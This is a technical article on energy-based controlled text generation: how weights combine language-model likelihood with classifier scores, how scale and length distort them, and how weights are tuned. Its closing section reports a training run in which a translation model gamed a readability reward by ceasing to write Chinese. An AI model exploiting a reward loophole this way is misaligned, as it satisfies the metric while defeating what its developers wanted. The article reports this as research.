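# Weights and thresholds in energy-based text decoding: combining language-model likelihood with classifier scores

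## Generating text by lowering an energy

Energy-based text decoding steers a language model without retraining it. Each candidate text has an energy, a single number that is low when the text is fluent and meets whatever other criteria matter. An algorithm then searches for low-energy texts. Most of the methods date from 2021 and 2022 and use GPT-2 or other models of that generation, which are very small by present standards.

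One example task is to continue an innocuous prompt in fluent English without toxic content. A language model on its own does this badly. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, had GPT-2 Large generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 nontoxic prompts. For 52% of the prompts, at least one continuation was toxic, meaning that Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, gave it 0.5 or more.

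### The energy of a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-probability of a whole continuation y is therefore a sum over its N tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σₙ log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

−log P measures how improbable the text is, in nats. One nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. Dividing −log P by the number of tokens N and taking the exponential gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing from at each step. A 20-token continuation with a perplexity of 25 has a −log P of 20 × ln 25, or about 64 nats.

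Papers in this field estimate fluency by perplexity, usually computed with a second, larger model. The estimate is rough, because very low perplexity often comes from repetition and stock words. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, therefore rank methods by how close their perplexity comes to that of unsteered text.

The other ingredient is a classifier, a model that takes a whole text and returns, for instance, the probability that it is toxic. Kumar and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small text-understanding model, on public comments that people had labelled toxic or nontoxic, and it was right about 93% of the time on comments held back for testing. Call its output the score f(y), where lower is better. The energy adds the two ingredients together, with room for more than one score:

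E(y) = −log P(y | x) + Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(y)

Each λᵢ is a weight, a fixed number that sets how much its score counts against fluency. The energy in turn defines a probability distribution over texts:

Q(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z = P(y | x) · exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ(y)) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The right-hand form shows that Q is the language model's own distribution with every text marked down according to its weighted scores, which is called an exponential tilt.

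Suppose one continuation has a −log P of 60 nats and a toxicity of 0.9, and a blander one has 64 nats and 0.05. The toxic text is about 55 times as probable as the bland one under the language model alone. With a toxicity weight of 10, the energies are 69 and 64.5, and the bland text is about 90 times as probable. With a weight of 2, the toxic text would still be about ten times as probable as the bland one.

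Comparing two texts in this way is easy because Z cancels, but calculating Z itself is infeasible. Z is a sum over all possible continuations, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

An algorithm can search for the single text with the lowest energy or draw samples from Q. The lowest-energy text is the same on every run and need not be good. Language models often give unusually high probability to repetitive sequences, and Kumar and colleagues saw repetition at the ends of many of their 50-token outputs. Sampling produces a variety of texts, each with probability proportional to exp(−E). In practice, a method can combine the two. For some tasks in *COLD Decoding*, Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) draw 16 or 32 samples per test case and keep the best one.

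These papers use different sign conventions. In the convention above, lower scores and lower energies are better. Kumar and colleagues follow it, and so does *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022), which adds up energies for fluency, the wanted attribute and closeness to a source text. In COLD, the functions fᵢ are higher for better texts, and the energy is −Σᵢ λᵢ fᵢ. But the COLD paper drops the minus sign when it writes out the energies for its three tasks, so minimizing those formulas as written pushes the text in the wrong direction.

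### Why not one token at a time

Ordinary generation runs from left to right, but lowering the energy token by token in the same way is difficult because toxicity is a property of the finished text. Liu and colleagues give the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither "her" nor "his" is an offensive next word, but "her" is much more likely to lead to violence. Some properties, unlike topic and formality, can be checked at every step. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, call these "prefix-checkable" and give the example of verse, where a program can keep to the metre by never choosing a word that breaks it.

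*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) sets out the difficulty exactly. Under Q, the probability of the next token is the language model's probability for it multiplied by a ratio. The numerator is the average of exp(−Σλf) over all the ways the model might finish the text after that token. The denominator is the same average taken before the token is chosen. Nobody can compute these averages over every possible ending, so any left-to-right method has to replace them with something that takes less computation.

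Four well-known methods do this in different ways:

- PPLM, from *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), uses the gradient of a classifier to shift the language model's internal activations before each token.
- FUDGE trains a classifier on unfinished texts, each labelled with how the finished text turned out, and multiplies the next-token probabilities by its predictions.
- GeDi takes a second language model that can write in either class, toxic or nontoxic, and applies Bayes' rule to get a class probability for every candidate token.
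- DExperts fine-tunes one small model on nontoxic text and another on toxic text. It adds the difference between their logits (the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities) to the main model's logits, multiplied by a strength that Liu and colleagues set at 2.0 for toxicity.

Kumar and colleagues object that left-to-right methods such as FUDGE don't account for global context. This seems too harsh on FUDGE, whose classifier estimates whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. In one of Yang and Klein's couplets, a line must end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear", and FUDGE writes "pretty" first so that "clear" will fall in the right place. The estimate can be wrong, and Yang and Klein say they cannot guarantee the attribute. However good its look-ahead, a left-to-right method also never goes back to change a token.

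Energy-based methods can revise any part of the text during generation, and the classifier only has to score complete texts. However, Kumar and colleagues report that their method takes 15 to 20 times as long as left-to-right generation, and the user has to set the output length in advance.

### One step of Langevin dynamics

The two best-known gradient methods are COLD and MuCoLA, the method of Kumar and colleagues. Both use Langevin dynamics, a sampling procedure that repeatedly moves a point down the slope of the energy and adds random noise. Without the noise, the procedure would be plain descent rather than sampling. Plain descent can get stuck in the nearest dip in the energy, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, while the noise lets the point move to other low regions.

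A slope requires a continuous space, but tokens are discrete, so both methods use continuous stand-ins for them. COLD holds a vector of logits at each position, with one number for every token in the vocabulary. The language model takes this in as a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. MuCoLA holds a single embedding at each position, which for GPT-2 Large means 1,280 numbers instead of about 50,000. When Kumar and colleagues tried the vocabulary-sized version, it ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens even on their largest GPU, while embeddings let them reach sequences of 500 tokens.

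MuCoLA's update, applied to the whole sequence of embeddings e, is

e ← Proj( e − η ∇E(e) + √(2ηβ) · z )

The sequence starts as random tokens. The language model and the classifier both process it, and their outputs give the energy E. Backpropagation then computes the gradient ∇E, which gives the direction to move each token's vector to raise the energy fastest. The update moves every vector in the opposite direction by a step of size η. Because the classifier scores the complete text, its gradient can change the first word in response to the last.

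The vector z is random noise drawn from a normal distribution, and β controls its strength. Kumar and colleagues lower β from 5 to 0.05 over the first 100 steps to shift from exploration to refinement, and they stop after at most 250 steps. MuCoLA also adjusts its weights as it runs. Proj replaces each vector with the nearest embedding in the model's table, so that every step ends on real tokens. Without this projection, most of the low-energy results were garbled text, because neural networks can give excellent scores to inputs that don't correspond to anything in the language.

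The language model and the classifier have to accept the same embeddings, so an off-the-shelf classifier will not work. Kumar and colleagues had to replace RoBERTa's embedding table with GPT-2's and fine-tune the resulting model.

COLD applies the same kind of update to its logits, typically for 2,000 steps with shrinking noise, and converts them to discrete text only at the end. Simply taking the highest logit at each position can give clumsy sentences. Qin and colleagues therefore restrict the choice at each position to the language model's few most likely tokens, given the words already fixed, and pick the one with the highest logit. For some tasks, they also allow required keywords. The resulting text is more fluent, but it doesn't exactly match the logits whose energy COLD was lowering.

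### How close the samples come to the target

In theory, Langevin dynamics with suitable noise and shrinking steps draws samples from exp(−E)/Z. That result applies to continuous variables, and *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) shows that it does not extend to COLD or MuCoLA. COLD samples from a density over the whole continuous space, which may have little relation to the distribution over actual token sequences. MuCoLA's projection means that gradients are measured only at the token embeddings, and these gradients do not determine how the energies of different texts compare.

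Du and colleagues checked both claims on a toy model with a two-word vocabulary, small enough for them to calculate the target exactly. COLD ended up far from the target, while MuCoLA came fairly close for some step sizes but never matched it exactly. Three of the same researchers had already made the same criticism of MuCoLA in *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023).

The error can be large. Du and colleagues used a GPT-2 model to generate restaurant reviews about a given type of food, with the usual sum of −log P and a weighted classifier term as MuCoLA's energy. MuCoLA's output matched the requested type 58% of the time, at a perplexity of 33. Their best sampler, which does have the correct target, reached 99% at a perplexity of about 5. These figures are rough, with 140 sentences per method, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Disappointing output may therefore come from the sampler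 and have little to do with the weight being tuned.

### Sampling without gradients

What makes the corrected samplers correct is an acceptance test called Metropolis–Hastings, and the test also works with no gradients at all. Mix and Match uses it that way. The algorithm blanks out one token at random, and BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, proposes a replacement. The new text y′ then takes the place of the old text y with probability

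min{ 1, [exp(−E(y′)) · q(yᵢ)] / [exp(−E(y)) · q(y′ᵢ)] }

where q is BERT's probability for a token at position i, given the rest of the text. Again Z cancels. If BERT finds the two tokens equally likely, the sampler always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and it accepts one that raises the energy by a nat 37% of the time. The q terms make up for BERT's habit of proposing common words more often. Mireshghallah and colleagues print the formula with the same q above and below the line, where it would do nothing; Ou gives the correct version.

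Mix and Match has the advantage of working with any classifier, since its sampler needs only the classifier's output, but it changes the text one token at a time. On a story-rewriting task, Qin and colleagues timed it at 33.5 seconds per sample, against 22.7 for COLD with a model of similar size, and thought that it tended to get stuck near the original story. They were comparing it with their own method, but the explanation is plausible for a sampler that changes so little at each step.

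Researchers now use the same weighted score to steer or rerank the outputs of much larger models. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists P(y) · exp(r(y)) among the targets for sampling from current LLMs. This target is the exponential tilt with r = −Σλf.

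## How weights are chosen by hand

### A weight as an exchange rate

A weight λ sets the trade-off between fluency and a score. Lowering the score by one unit reduces the energy as much as raising the log-likelihood by λ nats. With a toxicity weight of 10, for example, cutting a text's toxicity from 0.5 to 0.2 offsets a loss of 3 nats. The less toxic version therefore has the lower energy unless its probability under the language model is more than e³ (about 20) times lower.

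The choice of weight depends on the unit of the classifier score. A weight of 10 on a toxicity score from 0 to 1 gives the same energy as a weight of 0.1 on that score in percent. People also have little intuition for how large the penalty for a toxic text should be in nats. Ten nats is a factor of about 22,000 in probability, which may be too much or too little. In practice, researchers try several weights, look at the resulting texts and keep the setting they like best.

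The lowest-energy text depends only on the ratios between the weights, including the fluency term's weight of 1. Samples also depend on the overall size of the weights. Halving every weight does not change which text has the lowest energy, but a text that was 100 times as likely to be sampled as another becomes only 10 times as likely.

### The case for adding scores

Probability theory offers a justification for adding scores. Mireshghallah and colleagues start from two distributions over texts, one that favours well-formed sentences and one that favours positive sentiment. Multiplying them gives a product of experts, a distribution in which a text needs a reasonable probability under both, since a value near zero from either rules it out. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum of energies.

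In one case, the weight follows from Bayes' rule. Multiplying the language model's P(y) by a sentiment classifier's p(positive | y) gives the distribution of the model's own positive texts, as long as the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The classifier's score is therefore −log p(positive | y), with a weight of 1.

Researchers rarely use a weight of 1. For sentiment transfer, Mix and Match multiplies its classifier term by 100, which amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the hundredth power. If the classifier rates two equally fluent texts 99% and 90% likely to be positive, the first is 1.1 times as probable as the second with a weight of 1, and nearly 14,000 times as probable with a weight of 100. The larger weight controls sentiment more reliably, but the result is no longer the language model's distribution of positive texts.

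The other terms in these energies are not log-probabilities. Mix and Match measures fluency as the negative sum of BERT's raw logits for the words of the text. It measures closeness to a source text by edit distance, here the number of tokens that differ. For one task, it also counts the verbs in the text that appear on a list. Even the classifier term is ambiguous, because the paper describes it both as a raw logit and as −log p. As the classifier's probability p approaches 1, −log p levels off near zero, while a logit can keep improving.

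The sum still defines a valid distribution, because exp(−λf) is positive whatever f measures. Machine translation systems had long relied on this. Bertoldi, Haddow and Fouet (2009), in *Improved Minimum Error Rate Training in Moses*, consider it an advantage that the terms can be arbitrary functions of the sentences, such as a word count that penalizes long or short translations. But exp(−50 × edit distance) isn't the probability of anything, so Bayes' rule can't be used to determine whether 50 is the right weight. It also can't be used to determine the weight when the score is the probability of toxicity, as in the example above, rather than its logarithm.

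### COLD's weights

COLD shows what hand-picked weights look like. One of its tasks is abductive reasoning, in which the system gets the first and last sentences of a story and has to write the one in between. The energy has four terms:

- forward fluency, which measures how well the text follows from the first sentence,
- reverse fluency, which does the same from the last sentence backwards, using a language model trained to read from right to left,
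- future-token prediction, the log-probability that the language model gives to the last sentence after reading the new one,
- n-gram similarity, which measures overlap in word sequences. Here the sequences are single words, and the term rewards keywords from the last sentence.

Qin and colleagues chose the weights on a development set, which is a set of held-out examples used for tuning. They gave half the total weight to fluency and split it 6:4, with 0.3 for forward fluency and 0.2 for reverse fluency. They split the other half between prediction and similarity in the ratio 1:0.05, or about 0.48 and 0.02. These ratios are the better guide for reimplementing the method because the paper's appendix attaches the wrong symbols to the last two numbers, so the reverse fluency term has a weight of 0.2 in one sentence and 0.02 in the next.

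An ablation suggests that similarity matters, though it looks negligible from these numbers. The researchers removed one term at a time and had people rate the results on 125 examples.

| Energy | Grammar | Coherence with the last sentence | Overall coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 4.17 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Without reverse fluency (weight 0.2) | 4.35 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| Without prediction (weight 0.48) | 4.61 | 2.75 | 2.77 |
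| Without similarity (weight 0.02) | 4.54 | 2.73 | 2.69 |

Overall coherence, rated out of five, fell most when the term with the smallest weight was removed, dropping by 0.14. Removing the prediction term, which has 24 times the weight, lowered it by 0.06. So a term's weight doesn't measure its importance, because the weight is multiplied by the term's score and the two terms' scores are on very different scales.

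The ratings are noisy. Qin and colleagues give no error bars, and what appears to be the same full system has an overall coherence of 2.83 in one set of ratings and 2.92 in another. A gap of 0.06 could easily be due to chance, and even a gap of 0.14 is not overwhelming evidence of a difference. Still, the ratings show nothing close to the 24-to-1 ratio of the weights.

The grammar column shows that steering made the text less grammatical, since removing any of the three terms improved the grammar. For example, between "Arnold was scared of cats" and "Arnold dumped his girlfriend", COLD wrote "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover." This connects the story and contains the keyword, but it is missing the article before "girlfriend".

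The weights also changed from task to task. To write a sentence containing given keywords, COLD used 0.05 for similarity and 0.45 for prediction. To rewrite a story ending with as few changes as possible, it used 0.2 for similarity. This was ten times the weight in the abductive task, but in the rewriting task the similarity term compared sequences of two and three words with the original ending.

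Settings outside the energy function also affect this balance. One is k, the number of likely tokens from which COLD picks each final word. Raising k from 2 to 10 lowered the grammar rating from 4.38 to 4.09 and raised coherence with the last sentence from 2.88 to 3.09. Another is the use of perplexity to select the best sample. The weights were chosen with these settings in place, so there is no reason to expect them to stay right if k or the number of samples changes.

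### Two settings for the same task

Mix and Match makes it easier to see how the weights trade one term against another, because one of its terms counts changed tokens. The task is to reverse the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from Yelp reviews, for example by changing "worst" to "finest", while leaving the rest of each sentence alone. Mireshghallah and colleagues report two settings, both with a classifier weight of 100. The weight on edit distance is 25 in the setting they describe as having a higher weight on the classifier, and 50 in the one they describe as having a higher weight on edit distance.

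Suppose that changing a word doesn't affect fluency and that the classifier term is −log p, where p is the probability of the target sentiment. With an edit weight of 25, the change lowers the energy if it reduces the classifier term by more than 25/100, or 0.25 nats, which means multiplying p by more than about 1.28. With an edit weight of 50, the factor rises to about 1.65. The sampler accordingly changed fewer tokens at the higher weight, 1.8 per sentence instead of 2.8.

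The next table compares these two settings with others that Mireshghallah and colleagues tried. Accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier not used in the energy labeled with the target sentiment. BLEU measures overlap with human-written rewrites.

| Weights (classifier, fluency, edit distance) | Tokens changed | Accuracy | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 50 | 0.002 | 5.0% | 23.60 | 110 |
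| 100, 1, 50 | 1.8 | 82.85% | 19.71 | 192 |
| 100, 1, 25 | 2.8 | 90.00% | 15.75 | 164 |
| 100, 1, 0 | 7.1 | 96.5% | 2.89 | 143 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 8.4 | 84.5% | 1.12 | 3,825 |

Without a fluency term, the output is close to gibberish. The sampler almost never changes anything if it has the fluency term but no classifier. When both terms are used, lowering the edit weight raises accuracy and lowers BLEU. It also improves perplexity, probably because the fluency term also has more influence when edits are penalized less.

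Mireshghallah and colleagues call finding the weights simple, since the trade-off between the components is clear, but no row in the table is best on both BLEU and accuracy. A good rewrite keeps most of the original's words, so choosing by BLEU alone would lead to the first row, where the system returns the review almost unchanged. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would pick a setting that replaces seven tokens per sentence. The choice between 25 and 50 depends on whether seven percentage points of accuracy are worth the loss of faithfulness, given what the rewritten reviews are for.

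The classifier inside the energy is also a poor guide to choosing weights, because the sampler favors text that this classifier scores highly. Its figures for the two settings were 97.5% and 94.7%, well above the separate classifier's and much closer together.

Labels can mislead in the formality task as well, where the system makes informal sentences formal or the reverse. The energy here also includes a term based on BertScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. The setting labelled as having more BertScore weight raises that weight from 100 to 300, but it also raises the edit-distance weight from 15 to 50. BLEU rises from 17.78 to 27.71. When Mireshghallah and colleagues tripled the BertScore weight, apparently with everything else unchanged, BLEU reached only 18.85. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the higher edit-distance weight.

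Mix and Match uses a classifier weight of 40 at every length when generating text from a prompt. With this weight, a separate classifier found the requested sentiment in 65% of the 12-token texts and 69% of the 50-token ones. A constant weight could well have failed at one end of this range, because the fluency term grows in magnitude with the text, from an average of −160 at 12 tokens to −692 at 50, while the classifier still returns one number for the whole text. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task with a single classifier.

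### The cost of searching

The obvious systematic alternative to choosing weights by judgement is a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values. COLD's four weights add up to one, so there are three free ratios. Trying ten values for each ratio gives 1,000 settings, and each setting requires decoding the whole development set.

Qin and colleagues measured 33.6 seconds per sample for COLD with GPT2-XL on the story-ending task. At that speed, generating 16 samples for each of 200 development examples would take about 30 hours on one GPU. A thousand such runs would take 3.4 years, or five months on the eight-GPU server they used. Tuning takes less time with fewer terms and faster decoding. Mix and Match takes about 3 seconds to revise a sentence, so trying every combination of ten values for each of two weights on the 1,000 Yelp sentences would take three and a half days. Sampling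 and tuning for the whole Mix and Match paper occupied four GPUs for 10 to 14 days.

Tuning one ratio at a time takes 30 runs instead of 1,000. It finds the best combination only if each ratio's best value doesn't depend on the others, which is unlikely when the terms compete. COLD's round ratios suggest that they were chosen by a search more like this than a full grid search. Either kind of search has to be repeated for a new classifier or language model.

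### Learning the weights from data

Researchers in machine translation found a way to search for weights that takes less computation. The statistical systems of the 2000s ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of features such as translation probability, language-model probability and length. This sum is an energy with the sign reversed. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) proposed what became the standard method for setting the weights. The method starts by translating a development set with initial weights and keeping a list of the best candidates for each sentence.

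The features of a finished candidate don't depend on the weights, so if only one weight changes, by an amount γ, each candidate's total score is a straight line in γ. *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Neubig and Watanabe, 2016) gives an example with four candidates, whose scores are 2.5 − 0.8γ, 2 − 0.5γ, 1 − 0.2γ and −0.5 + 0.2γ. The first candidate scores highest until γ reaches 1.67, the second until 3.33, the third until 3.75, and the fourth after that. Testing one value in each of these four intervals therefore covers every possible γ, without translating anything again.

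The algorithm does this for all sentences together and picks the γ with the lowest total error. It adjusts the other weights in the same way until changing any single weight no longer lowers the error. Then it translates the development set with the new weights, adds the new candidates to the lists and repeats the procedure. The shortcut would suit any energy-based method that draws many texts and reranks them by a weighted sum.

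Minimum error rate training needs about a thousand development sentences with reference translations and an automatic measure of error, usually based on BLEU. The search often stops at a local optimum, so the algorithm restarts from random points, and repeated runs can produce noticeably different weights. The candidate lists cover only a tiny part of the possible translations. Neubig and Watanabe warn that if all the candidates are too short, the algorithm may push the weights much too far in favour of long translations.

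For steering, the bigger obstacle is finding an error measure. Prompts don't come with a correct nontoxic continuation to compare against, and a measure that combined toxicity with fluency would itself need a weight to balance the two. The Yelp task does have references, but tuning for BLEU would favour the setting that leaves the input text unchanged.

In *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (2018), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues learn the coefficients without an error measure. Their system combines a language model with several classifiers for qualities such as relevance and lack of repetition. It compares the total score of a human-written continuation with that of its own output, and shifts the coefficients in favour of the human one. This requires human continuations for many prompts, and it makes the output more like them. If the human texts are sometimes toxic, training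 does not push the coefficients towards ruling toxicity out, and users cannot specify how much is acceptable.

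## What happens when the scores have different scales

The weights multiply scores that come in different units, whether people choose the weights or an algorithm learns them. In *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, the paper on MuCoLA's predecessor MuCoCO, Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021) write that widely varying scales lead to "smaller scale objectives just getting ignored". Their example combines a classifier's negative log-probability, which has no upper limit, with a sentence similarity, which usually lies between 0 and 1. In the MuCoLA paper a year later, Kumar and colleagues add that weights are hard to tune, especially when the scores have different scales.

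The MuCoCO paper provides little evidence about the effect of different scales. It plots the progress of one machine translation, where the second objective was similarity in meaning to the source sentence. For every fixed weighting in the plot, one objective improved and the other did not. But Kumar and colleagues also present this plot as an example of a non-convex trade-off, and one translation isn't enough to tell whether the different scales or the non-convexity caused the failure.

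### When a difference in scale is harmless

If the difference in scale is constant, a different weight corrects it completely, as in the example of a toxicity score in percent. A constant offset is harmless too. Suppose someone replaces the score f by af + b, where a is a positive constant, and divides the weight by a:

(λ/a) · (af + b) = λf + λb/a

The last term is the same for every text. It cancels when two texts are compared, and its gradient is zero.

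MuCoCO's criticism of the weighted sum is still fair if the search for weights is too narrow. The weights in that sum add up to one, so with two scores and a grid of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, neither score can have more than nine times the weight of the other. If the similarity score needs 100 times the weight of the fluency term, it will seem to have no effect at any setting on the grid.

*BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) steers a language model by learning small adjustments to its logits. Liu, Khalifa and Wang kept the classifier's weight at 1 and tried fluency weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They chose 0.1, the smallest nonzero value they tried, so the best value could well be lower. Trying 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 would have taken about half as many runs and covered a much wider range.

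Searching a wider range of λ values doesn't help when the scale changes from one text to the next, because one λ cannot correct for two different scale factors.

### Where the scale changes

The table gives typical sizes for the scores that appear in these energies. Here p is the probability of toxicity.

| Score | Possible range | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| −log P, summed over the text | 0 upwards | 64 nats for 20 tokens and 161 for 50, at a perplexity of 25 |
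| Classifier probability, p | 0 to 1 | 0.9 for a toxic text, 0.05 for a mild one |
| Classifier log-probability, −log(1 − p) | 0 upwards | 2.3 for the same toxic text, 0.05 for the mild one |
| Cosine similarity of two sentences | −1 to 1 | Usually between 0 and 1 |
| BertScore, source against rewrite | About 0 to 1 | 0.89 to 0.96 at Mix and Match's main settings |
| Edit count | 0 to the number of tokens | 1 to 5 at Mix and Match's main settings |

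These sizes explain why tripling the BertScore weight had little effect in Mix and Match's formality task. Between the two settings that Mireshghallah and colleagues report, the number of changed tokens fell from 5.2 to 2.5, and BertScore rose from 0.89 to 0.93. With the second setting's weights, 50 per changed token and 300 on BertScore, the reduction in edits lowers the energy by 136 units, while the gain in BertScore lowers it by about 12, less than a tenth as much despite the much larger weight.

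Text length is the most obvious reason for a scale to change. Mix and Match's fluency term, for example, is more than four times as large at 50 tokens as at 12. But only differences between candidates affect the result, so if every 50-token candidate had the same fluency energy, the term would have no influence, however large it was.

However, the differences in BERT energy between texts also seem to grow with length. Mireshghallah and colleagues computed this energy for PPLM's texts and their own. The averages were −137.1 for PPLM and −160.4 for their system at 12 tokens, −237.1 and −271.0 at 20, and −606.1 and −692.3 at 50. The gap is therefore 23, 34 and 86, nearly in proportion to length. These figures are only a rough guide to the differences between candidates for one prompt, because they are averages over many texts and BERT energy favours the system that optimizes it.

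The scales also vary with the kind of text. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) scored Chinese translations with BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and TRank, a measure of reading difficulty. For translations by a Llama model, the standard deviation of TRank was 11 times that of BLEURT on social media text and 24 times on speech. On speech, a weight that balances the two scores for social media text would make readability count more than twice as much as intended.

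A new classifier can change the scale even if it ranks all texts in the same order as the old one. Suppose the new classifier's logits are twice as large. The toxic text in the table then goes from p = 0.9 to 0.988, and the mild one from 0.05 to 0.003. The difference between them in −log(1 − p) nearly doubles, from 2.25 to 4.40, so the old weight has nearly twice the effect.

Finally, the scale changes during decoding. MuCoLA starts from random tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, 20 random tokens have an average −log P of at least 216 nats, compared with 64 nats for 20 tokens of text with a perplexity of 25. The fluency term therefore falls by 150 nats or more as the text becomes readable, while a classifier probability can change by at most 1.

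### The same weight at 20 and 50 tokens

Take the toxic text with p = 0.9 and the mild one with p = 0.05, and suppose that the toxic text is more likely under the language model by 0.15 nats per token. At 20 tokens, this gives it an advantage of 3 nats. The mild text has the lower energy only if

λ · (0.9 − 0.05) > 3

which means that λ must exceed 3.5. At 50 tokens, the advantage is 7.5 nats and λ must exceed 8.8. With a weight of 5, the mild text is 3.5 times as probable as the toxic one at 20 tokens, but at 50 tokens the toxic text is 26 times as probable as the mild one.

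Using −log(1 − p) as the score lowers the required weight, because the two texts are then 2.25 units apart instead of 0.85. The weight must exceed 1.3 at 20 tokens and 3.3 at 50. But the longer text still needs 2.5 times the weight, so taking the logarithm doesn't correct for length.

The example assumes that every token adds to the toxic text's advantage. If the texts differ in only one word, the advantage may be 3 nats at either length, and a weight just above 3.5 works for both. The sampler in Mix and Match changes one token at a time, which may be why a constant weight of 40 gave similar results at 12 and 50 tokens.

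### Correcting for length

A common remedy is to divide −log P by the number of tokens N. In the example, the required weight is then 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, at both lengths.

This works for finding the lowest-energy text, but it badly distorts the distribution when sampling. Dividing −log P by 20 replaces P with its twentieth root, so a text that was 1,000 times as probable as another becomes only 1.4 times as probable, and samples would include a lot of gibberish. Multiplying the weight by N instead is better because it preserves the language model's distribution. A weight of 0.18N gives the required 3.5 at 20 tokens and 8.8 at 50.

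Multiplying by N is right only if differences in fluency grow in proportion to length. For texts that differ in one word, it makes the weight 2.5 times too large at 50 tokens. Random samples from a language model fall between these two cases. If their tokens contribute roughly independently, the standard deviation of −log P grows with the square root of N, and the weight should rise from 3.5 to about 5.6. A practitioner can check which rule fits by drawing a few dozen continuations at each length and measuring how much −log P varies.

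### When the classifier is too certain

Gradient methods have another problem with scale, because a score can be high and still have almost no slope. A classifier computes a logit z and converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). By the chain rule, the gradient of any score based on p is the gradient of z multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to z. This slope is p(1 − p) when the score is p, and p when the score is −log(1 − p).

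| Probability of toxicity | Slope of p | Slope of −log(1 − p) | Slope of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

With p as the score, a text that is 99% likely to be toxic gets only 4% of the push that a borderline text gets. The classifier has saturated, meaning that its output barely responds to changes in the text. A larger λ can make up for this, but it would be far too strong for borderline texts. With −log(1 − p), the push is strongest for the most toxic texts and fades as the text becomes harmless. The raw logit pushes equally hard on every text, which is too hard when the text is already harmless.

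MuCoLA uses the log form for this reason, "to improve its gradient profile". The log form also helps samplers that don't use gradients, because it makes a very toxic text easier to improve one word at a time. Suppose replacing one word lowers the toxicity probability p from 0.99 to 0.98. With a weight of 10, this reduces the energy by only 0.1 if the score is p, but by 6.9 if the score is −log(1 − p).

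Saturation doesn't always prevent a classifier from steering the text. BOLT uses the raw probability in its energy, yet in tests by Liu and colleagues it lowered the estimated probability of a toxic output from 0.31 to 0.11, while MuCoLA reached 0.14. Starting from the language model's ordinary output may have helped BOLT, because much of that output isn't toxic enough to saturate the classifier. Its optimizer, Adam, may also have helped by enlarging small gradients. However, Adam rescales the combined gradient of all the terms, so it doesn't strengthen a weak classifier term relative to fluency.

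The log form has no upper limit, so a confident mistake by the classifier can dominate the energy. If the classifier gives a harmless medical text a p of 0.9999, the penalty with a weight of 1.3 is about 12 nats. With the raw probability and a weight of 3.5, the penalty could never exceed 3.5 nats. The log form is also more sensitive to a change of classifier. When the classifier's logits are doubled, as in the earlier example, the required weight at 20 tokens falls from 1.3 to 0.7 with the log form, but only from 3.5 to 3.0 with p. For gradient methods, the log form is still better, preferably with an upper limit on the penalty.

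### What happens in training with several rewards

Some of the clearest evidence about scale comes from reinforcement learning, where developers train language models on sums of rewards, which are scores where higher is better. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

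Ichihara and colleagues prove that rewards with a large spread dominate this calculation. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the total's standard deviation. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training on the sum is almost the same as training on the second reward alone.

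Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Chinese. The two rewards were BLEURT and TRank, with the sign of TRank reversed so that easier text scored higher. Training with GRPO improved readability, but largely because the model stopped writing Chinese. The share of non-Chinese outputs rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. When they standardized each reward separately before adding them, a procedure they call MO-GRPO, the share was 5.6%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 33% of the time, and the MO-GRPO model's translations 72% of the time.

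Scale was only part of the problem. The readability measure also had a loophole that let non-Chinese text score well. When the researchers added a large penalty for such text, ordinary GRPO produced it 1.2% of the time and won 71.5% of the comparisons, against 74.0% for MO-GRPO. The difference in spread had made the loophole worth exploiting, but closing it removed most of the harm.

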